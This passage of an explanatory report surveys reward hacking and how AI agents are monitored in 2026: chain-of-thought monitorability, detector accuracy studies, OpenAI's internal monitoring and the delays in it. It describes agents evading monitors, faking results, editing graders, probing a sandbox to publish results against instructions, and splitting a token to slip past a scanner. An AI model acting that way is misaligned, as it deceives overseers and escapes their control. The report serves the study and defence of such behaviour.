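The rule also makes it harder to show users the raw reasoning, even though seeing it could help them report problems. Once the public can read the reasoning, a company has legal and reputational reasons to make it look safe, and the rule forbids training it to look safe.

Even a developer who follows the rule can put some pressure on the reasoning. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to look good can change how the model reasons. Repairing tasks has a subtler effect, because if a developer fixes every loophole the monitor finds, those left in the next training run are the ones the monitor missed.

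Reasoning can also become uninformative when training involves no monitor. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three open models with deliberately wrong rewards. One task asked for an answer within a word limit but rewarded only answers that exceeded it. The models learned to write up to three times the limit while still reasoning about how to stay within it. A coding task rewarded programs that passed some but not all of the tests. Across all tasks and models, a monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the hacks on average.

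This monitor was given the task and the reasoning but not the final answer, and a monitor with the answer could simply have counted the words. The rewards were also more perverse than most accidental errors would be. But the experiment shows that a model can learn to hack without ever mentioning the hack in its reasoning, even if nobody penalises the reasoning.

Yan and Hewitt also tested a way to make the reasoning informative again. They had a language model look at sample answers and their rewards, then describe what it guessed the reward favoured. With that description in the prompt during training, the models discussed the real target much more openly, and the two monitoring scores rose by 24 and 42 points on average. This approach encourages disclosure without punishing any particular thought, and the developer doesn't need to know the hack in advance.

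### Where the method stands after GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI continued to rely on the method. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* repeated that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than reading actions and outputs alone. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, warned that this advantage could be fragile if training methods, data or scale changed. In early 2026, OpenAI reported a reassuring finding, stated in the title of its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*.

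GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has much more control over its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a model must follow an instruction about how it reasons, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

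Astra's reasoning also gave monitors less evidence in evaluations that didn't ask it to hide anything, mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. When OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length, much of the gap between Astra and Sol disappeared. One exception was short reasoning on coding tasks with no honest solution. Sol tended to say that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described similar workarounds as ordinary code organisation. OpenAI considers this wording mildly euphemistic but doesn't treat it as proof of deliberate concealment.

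In another evaluation, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack. When Astra's instructions mentioned that such a monitor was in use, Astra wrote much less reasoning and the monitor caught far fewer attacks. Nobody had asked Astra to evade it. Some successful attacks involved no written reasoning. A monitor that also read the actions still caught all of them.

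OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges the decline but argues for keeping the method. The company regards training models to behave well as its main protection and monitoring as an additional layer that also shows where training has failed. Most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which the model was told to evade, and OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. OpenAI's monitors for Astra in production read actions as well as reasoning, so they still have evidence when the reasoning leaves something out. However, on average across OpenAI's standard, non-adversarial tests, even monitors with the full record did worse on Astra than on Sol at most output lengths.

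OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide one line of reasoning inside text about something else. In one test, the model had to secretly solve a hard maths problem while doing a programming job. It sometimes succeeded, but a monitor reading everything always noticed. OpenAI concludes that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to misbehaviour that needs little written reasoning.

That limit is less reassuring for reward hacking than for an elaborate plot. Calling exit(0) takes one line, and a hack is often attractive because it needs less thought than the real task. Models also appear to be getting better at solving problems without writing anything down. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra could solve competition maths problems that take people about 31 minutes with a 50% success rate, compared with under 4 minutes for Sol. The institute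 cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, and it did not test whether Astra evades monitors.

*Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also objects that a task may need written reasoning without needing any incriminating reasoning. An agent could use its chain of thought for the harmless parts of a job, such as working out a file's structure, and never write down why it wants the file. The post argues that OpenAI should already have less confidence in its monitors, and that if improved capability alone explains the decline, the method probably won't last another year.

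The cause is still disputed. OpenAI attributes the decline to the model's greater intelligence and denies that it trained directly on the reasoning or that the model's design was responsible. *Astra is hard to monitor* finds the drop too large to be explained by greater capability alone and points to recurrent depth, a design that reuses parts of the network to do more computation between written words. OpenAI says Astra uses only a little recurrent depth. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about competitors copying the design and extending it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning readable.

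Both sides agree that reading a model's reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to catch misbehaviour. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes the company's ability to rely on the method as "progressively diminishing". On the published tests, reading the reasoning alone no longer dependably catches Astra, but reading it together with the actions still catches blatant misbehaviour. Activation probes, which OpenAI already uses as a first filter, don't depend on written reasoning, but Wong and colleagues' experiments suggest that training could defeat them too if the probes' output were used in the reward.

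## 2026: how accurate the tested detectors are

Several research groups published accuracy figures for reward-hacking detectors in 2026. They tested LLM judges, small classifiers that read text, activation probes and checks against a protected score. All the figures come from evaluations or training experiments, not production. Most of the hacks came from agents that researchers had prompted or trained to hack.

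Many of the studies report AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen hack a higher score than a randomly chosen honest run. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC measures only the ranking. Anyone who runs a monitor also has to choose the score at which it raises an alert, and that choice affects both recall and the false-positive rate.

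### Telling a hack from an honest failure

Kezendirane's order-checking task contains the hardest case for a judge, because a careless agent and an agent that deletes unfinished orders from its list can earn the same perfect score. To tell them apart, a judge has to find the deletion in the log and work out how it affected the score.

Kezendirane tested several judges on this task, using 60 runs by an agent that nobody had told to hack. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite flagged 9 of the 14 hacking attempts, 1 of the 35 honest failures and none of the 9 honest successes. Its AUC was 0.80 when the hacking attempts were compared only with honest failures that had inflated scores. An 8-billion-parameter judge with the same prompt scored 0.64. With only 14 attempts, the 95% interval for Gemini's AUC runs from 0.66 to 0.93, so its real advantage over the 8-billion-parameter judge could be small.

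More evidence didn't help Gemini. One version of the test added a record of what each action had changed, such as which required orders had left the agent's list. This record nearly reveals the answer, but Gemini caught 9 attempts with it and 11 without it. With a different prompt, the record helped the smaller judge catch three more attempts but doubled its false alarms on honest failures.

In a later set of runs, the smaller judge flagged 48% of honest failures and 35% of honest successes, so it seems to have classified ordinary work as suspicious. Nearly all of those failures had a visible score below the agent's real progress, so there was no inflated score to detect.

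A check with two rules beat every judge on the known hacks. It flagged any agent that removed an unfinished order from the list or marked an order complete without valid evidence. It caught all 14 attempts and raised one false alarm among the honest failures. It can't catch a trick that nobody has written a rule for, such as padding the list with extra orders, which Gemini also missed.

The smaller judge flagged all 25 scripted examples of the extra-orders trick and none of 25 honest runs that looked similar. But every one of its explanations wrongly described the agent as having removed required orders. A reviewer who checked such an explanation against the log would probably dismiss the alert, even though it was correct.

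### Finding one command in a long record

Kezendirane's agents took at most 30 actions, whereas an agent doing research can issue hundreds of commands. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, built a benchmark called HackBench from records of this length. Its agents worked on 13 machine-learning research tasks. The median record has more than a million characters and 264 commands, and only one of those commands is part of a hack. HackBench covers eight types of hack:

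| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Fabrication | Writing result files that report a perfect score |
| Grader hijack | Editing the grader to keep the best of several runs instead of their average |
| Label leakage | Adding held-out test data to the training data |
| Omission | Reporting the best saved version of a model when the task asks for the final one |
| Synthetic substitution | Replacing the required evaluation model with a smaller one |
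| Skipping the work | Presenting stored predictions from earlier methods as a new method |
| Overfitting | Forcing predictions to match the known balance of classes in the test set |
| Measurement exploit | Returning meaningless text quickly during a speed test |

The agents rarely hacked when told not to, so the researchers collected only 41 natural examples. They made another 128 by having a language model insert hacking commands into real records and adjust the later outputs to match. Two other models checked the results, and people decided the cases where the models disagreed.

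A judge reads the whole record and lists the numbers of the commands it considers hacking. Claude Opus 5 did best: on average, it found 73% of the hacking commands in a record, and 70% of the commands it listed were correct. GPT-5.6 Sol found 69%, but only 55% of the commands it listed were correct. The open model GLM-5.2 found 33%. The benchmark's main score, F1, combines the two percentages for each record and averages the results. Claude Opus 5 scored 64.9 out of 100, and six of the eight models scored below 53.

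This is a stricter test than raising an alert. A judge that flags the hacking command and two harmless ones next to it gets a lower precision score, even though an alert about that run would have been correct. HackBench contains no honest runs, so it can't be used to measure the false-positive rate for whole trajectories. The natural examples may also be easier to detect than average, because GPT-5.6 Sol selected the candidates and any hacks it missed were left out.

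Longer records are harder to judge. Kezendirane cites work by Martin and Roger in which monitors based on leading models missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity. Splitting the record may help. Li and colleagues divided each record into eight parts when they screened for natural hacks, because this had the highest recall of the arrangements they tried in a pilot.

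### A small classifier trained on text

Running a large model over every trajectory is expensive. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) used a single laptop to train a 14-million-parameter model to detect hacks instead. The model turns each trajectory into a list of 128 numbers. Each training trajectory had labels for whether the agent earned the reward, whether it hacked and whether someone had told it to hack. Training moved the lists for trajectories with the same labels closer together and those with different labels further apart. A simple statistical classifier then uses a trajectory's list to estimate the probability of a hack.

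The data came from Terminal-Wrench, a collection of runs on command-line tasks. The test set contained 690 finished trajectories, of which 223 were hacks. At a 5% false-positive rate, the classifier caught 83% of the hacks (about 185) and wrongly flagged about 23 of the 467 honest runs. On a smaller and easier part of the test set, it caught 91% of the hacks, while a judge based on GPT-5.4 caught 71%. Belenky and colleagues estimate that the judge costs about a cent per trajectory and the classifier about a ten-thousandth of a cent, but they didn't measure either cost.

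The classifier depends heavily on the agent's written reasoning. When the researchers removed that text, recall fell from 83% to 9% at the same false-positive rate. A new classifier trained without the reasoning reached 23%. It tended to catch agents that searched for the checking program or printed its contents, and to miss those that only listed and opened files, as an honest agent would. Recall fell less for LLM judges, to 44% on the wider collection when they saw only actions and outputs. The March 2025 study had found a weaker dependence on reasoning. This dependence matters more now that GPT-6 Astra often writes very little reasoning.

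The 83% may also be too high because the classifier may partly have learned to recognise the style of rewritten messages. The hacking agents had been prompted to hack, and their messages often mentioned the prompt. To hide this, Terminal-Wrench used a language model to rewrite the messages in the hacked runs. Its descriptions of the honest runs mention no rewriting. Belenky and colleagues removed about a third of the rewritten runs because traces of the prompt remained, but that wouldn't remove a difference in style.

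Small changes to the text can cause the classifier to make errors. In an artificial sequence, replacing a single token raised the estimated probability of a hack from 0.3% to 88%. In a more realistic test, Claude Haiku reworded the reasoning in 30 hacks that the classifier had detected, without changing any commands, and the classifier then missed 7 of them.

### Reading the model's internal activity

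Activation probes avoid some of these problems because they don't need the agent to write its plan down. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a detector that reads the internal activity Qwen3-8B, a small open model, already produces as it writes code. One version scores each token and averages the eight highest scores, so a long stretch of ordinary code doesn't dilute a short suspicious passage. Once the code is finished, the full detector combines several such readings with 22 simple features of the files, some of which show whether the code contains inputs or outputs copied from the visible tests.

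The test used 40,552 trajectories on 315 programming problems not used in training. The full detector had 99% recall at a 1% false-positive rate. Its AUC was 0.997, averaged over comparisons between runs on the same problem. Internal activity alone had an AUC of 0.987, and the file features alone 0.985. Anyone with the finished files can compute the file features, and access to the model's internals added only a little accuracy in this test.

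The prompts made the hacks unusually blatant. They instructed the agent to make the tests pass "by any means necessary". When the agent couldn't edit the tests, the prompt also counted recognising the example inputs and printing the expected outputs as success. An earlier prompt without that permission produced no cheating in 160 runs. Jiang and colleagues state that the detectors' accuracy on deployed agents has not yet been measured.

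In the study, detectors were much better at spotting attempted hacks when their training data labeled all attempts as hacks, not only the successful ones. An agent may delete one failing test and still fail another, so its hack doesn't work. If the training data counts only successful hacks, that run is labeled honest. Among test problems where the agent could edit the tests, there were 2,478 attempts but only 333 successes. Detectors trained on successes alone scored between 0.13 and 0.65 at ranking attempts above honest runs, and most did worse than guessing. The same designs trained on attempts scored at least 0.94. A company that trains a detector only on hacks that fooled its checks could therefore teach it to treat failed attempts as normal.

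Jiang and colleagues also used their detector as a penalty in training, where Wong and colleagues' probes had failed. With strong penalties, the share of passing solutions that were hacks fell from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the detector stayed accurate. The AUC of a classifier based on word frequencies fell from 0.96 to 0.14 on the passing solutions as the model learned to write hacks with few comments. At the weakest penalty, 81% of passing solutions were still hacks, even with the internal-activity detector. The two studies used different models, tasks and penalties, so it isn't clear why only one set of probes stayed accurate. Jiang and colleagues' longest training run was only 360 steps.

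Two other studies tested probes on models that researchers had trained to hack. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) trained versions of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on different mixtures of reward-hacking examples and ordinary instructions. They trained their probe on the versions whose training data had only hacking examples and the versions whose data had none. Measured against GPT-4o's verdicts on the answers, the probe had an F1 between 0.76 and 0.96, where 1 is perfect, for every version trained on any hacking examples. These models answered prompts and didn't act as agents. The probe's training labels showed which version wrote each answer, not whether the answer contained a hack, so the probe may partly recognise the version.

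A follow-up, *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026), used the probe on agents in a text-based household game. The researchers had added actions that raise the score without doing the task, such as choosing an easier grader. At each step, the detector estimated whether the agent's next action would be a hack. Its AUC was 0.77 for versions of the model Qwen. Only 184 of the 7,322 steps were hacks. Flagging the riskiest 20% of steps caught 68% of the hacks, which works out to about 125 hacks in 1,460 alerts, or about one in twelve.

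A high probe reading didn't mean the agent was about to hack. The version of Qwen trained only on hacking examples had the highest average reading but chose the easier grader in 1% of steps. The version trained on an equal mixture had a lower reading and chose it in 22.5%. The probe appears to measure something closer to a tendency to hack, and whether the agent acts on it depends on the situation.

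### Checking the score against a protected copy

A detector can also check whether the reported score is true instead of reading what the agent wrote. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) does this for agents that train machine-learning models. The agent can edit the files in its workspace, including the program that evaluates the model and reports the score. In the protected settings, a clean copy of that program outside the workspace recomputes the score. The system also checks whether the agent has changed the evaluation program and logs any attempt by the training code to open held-out test data.

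Two scores can differ without hacking. They did in 11 of 240 control runs in which the agent could edit the evaluation program but changed nothing. The system marks such a case inconclusive unless it also finds a changed program or forbidden file access. With this rule, there were no false positives in 960 control runs. But an agent that changes nothing is an easy control, so the test can't show how often the system would wrongly flag an honest agent that had repaired a bug in the evaluation program.

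The agents in the main experiment used two open models, TinyLlama and a version of Qwen. They edited the evaluation program in half of their runs without being told to. The study counts any such edit as attempted tampering. Using the clean copy for the official score made the edits useless but increased running time by roughly 25–31%. It didn't stop a scripted attacker from training on the test data. Preventing that required a separate block on the test files.

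This approach needs a trustworthy score for comparison, which a benchmark has but a company with a business target often lacks. At the hypothetical support desk, the nearest equivalent is the customers' answers, which arrive three days late.

### What the scores mean for ten million trajectories

Suppose a company runs the text classifier on 10 million trajectories, of which 1 in 1,000 contains a hack. That makes 10,000 hacks and 9,990,000 honest runs. With 83% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, the classifier catches 8,300 hacks and raises 499,500 false alarms, so only 1.6% of its alerts are real. With the 99% recall and 1% false-positive rate from Jiang and colleagues' test, 9% would be real.

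At 83% recall, half of the alerts would be real only if the classifier flagged no more than about 1 in 1,200 honest runs. The test sets in these studies are too small to confirm a rate that low. Belenky and colleagues' test had 467 honest runs. Even if the classifier had flagged none of them, its actual false-positive rate could plausibly have been as high as 0.6%, which would mean about 64,000 false alarms in this example.

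A company can instead send the first set of alerts to a stricter detector. Suppose this second detector keeps 80% of the real hacks it receives and 1% of the false alarms. The last row of the table shows the result if it keeps 10% of the false alarms.

| | Hacks flagged | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector only | 8,300 | 499,500 | 1.6% |
| Second detector keeps 1% of false alarms | 6,640 | 4,995 | 57% |
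| Second detector keeps 10% of false alarms | 6,640 | 49,950 | 12% |

The second stage makes the alerts far more useful but lowers overall recall from 83% to 66%. At Belenky and colleagues' rough prices, running an LLM judge on all 10 million trajectories would cost about $100,000, while running it only on the 500,000 that the classifier flags would cost about $5,000.

The 10% case may be the more realistic one. The only honest runs that reach the second detector are those the first wrongly flagged, so a false-positive rate measured on ordinary runs is too low. Belenky and colleagues found direct evidence of overlap between their classifier and the GPT-5.4 judge. When they deleted the actions that mattered most to the classifier, the judge's accuracy usually fell too. The judge also gave a median suspicion score of 0.94 out of 1 to agents that had been told to hack but hadn't done so, compared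 with 0.05 for ordinary honest runs.

A second stage that uses different evidence should repeat fewer of the first stage's mistakes. If the first detector reads the agent's text, the second could check the files, the network log or an independent score. A replay like Kezendirane's would directly test whether the suspect action had inflated the score, but it requires resetting the environment, which usually isn't possible with a customer's live database.

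### Which detectors can raise an alert before the run ends

Most of these tests used recordings of finished runs. Some of the designs could work on partial runs, but they might not detect a hack in time.

| Detector | Evidence of early detection |
|---|---|
| Kezendirane's judges and rules | None. Both read completed runs |
| HackBench judges | None. Judges received the full record |
| Belenky and colleagues' text classifier | None. The test used finished trajectories |
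| Jiang and colleagues' activity detector | Scored partial final turns taken from recordings |
| Wilhelm and colleagues' probe (March) | Produced a reading for each token but made one decision per answer |
| Wilhelm and Kao's probe (June) | Estimated the risk of the next action, but on recorded data |
| Atinafu and Cohen's checks | Blocked access to test data immediately. The score comparison came at the end |

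The text classifier might work on partial records, which would allow an alert before the hack. More than half of what influenced its score on hacked runs came from the first fifth of the run, when agents tended to inspect the checking program, a step that comes before the hack. But an honest agent may also read the tests before it starts work, and the study didn't measure how many honest agents an early alert would flag.

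Jiang and colleagues tested early detection more directly. They took stored runs, cut the final turn at fixed points and scored the part before each cut. Three-quarters of the way through the turn, the version of the detector that uses only internal activity had an AUC of 0.95. They describe these results as retrospective. They chose the cut-off points using the known length of each turn and didn't record when the hack began, so the agent might already have written it by the three-quarter mark or not yet have started. The test therefore doesn't show how soon after a hack begins the detector would catch it. The 8 milliseconds reported for the full detector is processing time.

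The best time to read a probe may also vary between models. In Wilhelm and colleagues' study, the hacking signal in Llama was strongest early in the reasoning and then faded, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. An alert tuned to Llama's early signal might give little warning of hacking in Qwen.

Atinafu and Cohen's file block is the only control here that acted during the run. It blocked the training code when it tried to open the test data. The system doesn't need to judge the agent's intentions, because training code has no legitimate reason to read those files. But a company can't simply block a support agent from closing tickets as duplicates, because the agent has to be able to do that.

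### Comparing several agents' records

None of the scores above was measured on a team of agents. Research on teams mostly concerns sabotage or collusion, and no published test appears to give both recall and a false-positive rate for reward hacking spread across several agents' records.

*Red-Teaming Multi-Agent Attacks for Loss-of-Control Risks* (2026) describes two ways to monitor a team of agents secretly carrying out a harmful side task. The monitor can score each agent's trajectory separately and raise an alert if any score is high enough, or it can read all the trajectories together with timestamps. The paper treats joint reading as a best case because a monitor at a large AI company is unlikely to know which of the many agents are working together. The support-desk company has an advantage because it knows which three agents handle each ticket.

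Scoring agents separately also increases false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of honest trajectories and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one trajectory in 14% of honest three-agent teams. The monitor would probably still miss the support desk's false duplicates. Reading the agents' records together could reveal them, but the HackBench results suggest that hacks are hard to find even in a single agent's record.

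*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes dedicated overseer agents, modelled on the teams that watch financial markets. An overseer would read the other agents' messages, tool call details and writes to shared memory. It could slow the agents down or call in a person, and it would have no stake in the score they are trying to raise. On the support desk, the overseer would see the note that a duplicate closure "passes check". But the proposal targets collusion, and an overseer looking for secret coordination might ignore a note the resolver wrote openly.

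Some evidence suggests that comparison helps when the records come from separate attempts instead of a team. Kezendirane cites a benchmark by Deshpande and colleagues in which the best model detected 63% of coding hacks when it could compare runs, and 45% when it could not. The mix of honest and hacked runs strongly affected the results. If a workflow's habits spread through shared memory until most tickets are falsely closed as duplicates, a judge that looks for the odd one out may pick the honestly closed ticket.

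Records from different dates can also show when reward hacking began. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that searches the logs of a training run for the point where hacking started. The researchers had planted known biases in the LLM judge that supplied the reward, so they could check the agent's findings. Their agent located the start better than general coding agents. The analysis mainly used one small model in training. Still, a company could search its tickets in a similar way, working back from the day the closing rate and the customers' answers began to diverge.

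## March to July 2026: OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents at work, and how delay is counted

The detectors described so far analyzed recordings that researchers had collected or staged. In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for real sessions in which its own staff use coding agents. This is internal deployment, not production for customers, and all the performance figures are self-reported.

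### The March system and its numbers

OpenAI published its account of the monitoring on 19 March. The monitor was an LLM judge built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of the company's most powerful models. According to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026), the judge received the full conversation, including the agent's chain of thought, tool calls and tool results. After each session, the judge assigned it a category and a severity level. Serious cases went to OpenAI's safety oversight and security incident teams.

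Some readers worried about using the newest model to check agents of the same generation, because a model with bad intentions might not report a copy of itself. A member of OpenAI's monitoring team replied that several monitors, including some older models, read every trajectory.

In five months the system processed tens of millions of trajectories. It covered all but 0.1% of internal coding traffic, and most of the uncovered traffic came from custom or local setups. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate alert, many of them deliberate tests by OpenAI staff. No real conversation triggered an alert at the highest level.

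"Tens of millions" means at least 20 million, so if each conversation is one trajectory, at most 1 in 20,000 triggered a moderate alert. Even if every alert had been false, the false-positive rate at that level would be about 0.005%, far lower than any rate the studies in the previous section could confirm. But a monitor can have a rate that low because it flags very little, and the recall of OpenAI's monitor can't be calculated from these figures.

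Other evidence suggests that agents misbehave more often than this. In Transluce's study of real coding sessions, 1.9% of sessions in the public dataset contained severe monitor evasion. At that rate, 380,000 of 20 million sessions would contain it. The two studies covered different users and models and defined severity differently, so the comparison doesn't prove that OpenAI's monitor missed hundreds of thousands of cases, but it does show how much a count of alerts depends on where the company sets the threshold.

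The zero at the top level is little evidence about reward hacking, because OpenAI reserved that level for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. An agent that edits a test to finish a job would presumably rank lower.

### What the monitor found

Most of the behaviour OpenAI described was not reward hacking. In one case, an agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it. It disguised suspicious content and built a payload in small steps so that no single step looked wrong. Eventually it switched to a method that respected the restriction. Other agents encoded commands to evade monitors, called other copies of themselves to escape restrictions, or tried to upload files to the public internet.

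An agent that gets around a permission error and then does the job has completed the intended task by forbidden means. If it instead invents the data it couldn't reach and reports success, that is reward hacking. The OpenAI team member said the main problem was agents' obsession with completing the task "/seeming to do so", and seeming to complete a task includes reward hacking. The figure of 1,000 alerts doesn't separate reward hacking from tasks completed by forbidden means.

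In one case unrelated to any measure of success, an automated process had asked a model for the time hundreds of times. The model began to reply with messages that looked like instructions to its user, including one to delete the folder that holds the user's login keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attack.

The monitor also helped OpenAI fix problems. Tarre reports that in the "Access is denied" case, the developer's prompt had encouraged the behaviour, and that rewording the prompt made similar incidents less common but did not eliminate them.

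### The parts of a delay

After a hack, the record of it waits until the monitor reads it, the monitor processes it, a person decides whether the alert is real, and the command to stop the agent takes effect. Detection latency is the time the first two steps take. Interruption time includes all four if a person must approve the stop.

OpenAI's system reviewed sessions "within 30 minutes of completion", so the delay is counted from the end of the session. If an agent begins a six-hour session at 09:00 and rewrites a failing test at 09:20, the monitor may not review the session until 15:30, 30 minutes after it ends. The hack would then have gone unreviewed for 6 hours 10 minutes, even though the monitor met its 30-minute limit.

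The table compares this with a monitor that reads the record every 10 minutes while the agent works. The second monitor's processing time and the times for triage and stopping are invented.

| | Reads after the session | Reads every 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting until the monitor reads the hack | 5 h 40 min | up to 10 min |
| Processing | up to 30 min | 2 min |
| **Detection latency** | **up to 6 h 10 min** | **up to 12 min** |
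| Human triage | 20 min | 20 min |
| Stop taking effect | session already over | 1 min |
| Agent keeps working after the hack for | 5 h 40 min | up to 33 min |

With the first monitor, the agent runs until it finishes, and the alert arrives half an hour later. The employee may already have used the code by then. With the second, most of the remaining delay is human triage, so speeding up the review would help more than speeding up the monitor.

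Session length can add more delay than the 30 minutes. If a hack is equally likely at any moment, the time between the hack and the end of the session is on average half the session's length, which is five minutes for a ten-minute session but three and a half days for a week-long one. Reading the record only after the session ends is therefore reasonable for short jobs but poor for long ones.

A monitor that checks a six-hour session every ten minutes makes 36 checks. If it rereads the record from the start each time, and the agent writes at a steady pace, it reads 18.5 times as much text as a monitor that reads the record once. Reading only the newest ten minutes avoids this repetition, but the monitor may then miss a hack whose steps are spread over more than one ten-minute stretch.

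Triage can also fail because reviewers dismiss correct flags, which faster review wouldn't fix. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises. Human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false positives, and those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. When Anthropic froze changes to its environments for about a month in spring 2026, it flagged over 10% of those in use for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks.

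### How much employees' reports can prove

OpenAI's main evidence about the monitor's recall on real work was a comparison with employee reports. The monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, and it had found further incidents that nobody had reported.

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), considers this weak evidence because employees may notice only obvious misbehaviour. In a hypothetical set of 100 hacks, 20 are blatant and 80 are subtle. Employees report 10 of the blatant ones, while the monitor catches all 20 blatant hacks and 20 of the subtle ones. The monitor has then flagged every case that employees reported and 30 that they didn't, as OpenAI describes, but its recall is only 40%.

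Employee reports are probably a poorer guide to reward hacking than to other misbehaviour, because a successful hack looks like finished work. Employees can easily notice an agent that uploads a file or argues with an error message, but they are less likely to report a passing test that the agent has quietly rewritten.

A reader raised a similar objection, asking OpenAI how it tested the monitor against attacks designed to evade it. The OpenAI team member answered that a model would first have to devise such an attack, and that the monitors should detect the planning because current models' reasoning was easy to monitor and hard for the models to control. They added that testing the monitor against models trained to hide their reasoning was now a high priority.

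The answer was reasonable in March, but it depended on models having limited control over their reasoning, and within six months GPT-6 Astra proved far better at controlling its own. The answer also assumed that a hack needs a plan, but a one-line hack such as exit(0) does not.

OpenAI also tested its latest monitor on an agent that tries to sabotage changes to code, and the monitor performed perfectly. But OpenAI acknowledged that the test was easier for the monitor than real deployment in several respects, and that it couldn't yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor missed in open-ended work.

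Reading a random sample of unflagged sessions would be the most direct way to measure this, but the sample would have to be very large if hacks are rare. If 1 unflagged session in 10,000 contained a hack, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. OpenAI's system also showed people only the conversations that looked problematic, partly to limit how much of their colleagues' work they read. GovAI recommends that companies plant realistic synthetic attacks and publish the share that reach a human reviewer, along with the time from attack to detection. Because a planted attack has a known starting time, this test could measure the delay from the start of an attack to its detection, which "within 30 minutes of completion" does not give.

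### The long-running model of July 2026

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described an internal model that could work alone for very long periods, so reading its sessions only after they ended would mean an especially long delay. The general-purpose model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI had allowed limited internal use under monitoring, but paused access after the model misbehaved in ways that tests before deployment had not revealed.

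One incident came from an internal evaluation on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post the result only on Slack, but the contest's instructions asked entrants to submit results publicly on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and published the result.

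The improvement was genuine, so this wasn't reward hacking, but it shows the limits of a quick response. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cited it. The best time to intervene was during the hour of searching, when a monitor that read the record every ten minutes would have had about six chances to detect it.

The other incident was an attempt at reward hacking. OpenAI had asked the model to solve a problem. The model found that other systems had submitted successful solutions, which were private, and tried to retrieve them from the system that ran the evaluation. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model then split the token into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them only when the program ran, so that the scanner never read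 the whole string. The model wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

OpenAI concluded that checking one action at a time was no longer enough, because each step in such a sequence can look acceptable on its own. Its new monitor follows the whole trajectory as it develops and looks for signs that the model is bypassing a restriction. It can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the record and decides whether to continue.

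An automatic pause stops the agent before a human makes a decision. With the invented times in the table, it would cut how long the agent keeps working after the hack from 33 minutes to 13, because nobody has to finish triage first. OpenAI doesn't report the actual figure or how often the monitor reads the trajectory.

False alarms become more disruptive, though, because each one now interrupts someone's work. Suppose the monitor checks a six-hour session 36 times and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm. If these errors are independent, about 30% of sessions without misbehavior would be stopped at least once. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to reduce unnecessary interruptions. The user also decides whether to continue, and a user who wants the task finished may dismiss an alert too readily.

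To test the new safeguards, OpenAI ran the model again in a small set of internal environments where it had previously misbehaved. Unlike in a replay of a fixed recording, the model acted afresh each time and didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity. It did not publish the number of runs or the share of actions caught.

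In one of the misses, the model had no good reason to connect to other machines assigned to its user or to try to connect to other employees' machines, but it did both. In another, it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill, but the command timed out before it ran. A severity rating based on the harm done would make this miss look minor, although the command might have run on a faster machine.

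Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, praised OpenAI for taking the model offline and publishing the details. He objected that the company hadn't explained why its earlier system caught the incident only afterwards, or how the new one would catch behaviour nobody had anticipated. Reading records only at the end of a session could explain part of the delay, but OpenAI doesn't confirm that it did. Mowshowitz also argued that the model would still try to break its restrictions and that OpenAI was mainly getting better at catching it.

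OpenAI also changed the model. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember those instructions kept them aligned for longer. The company restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards over the next several weeks.

### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose

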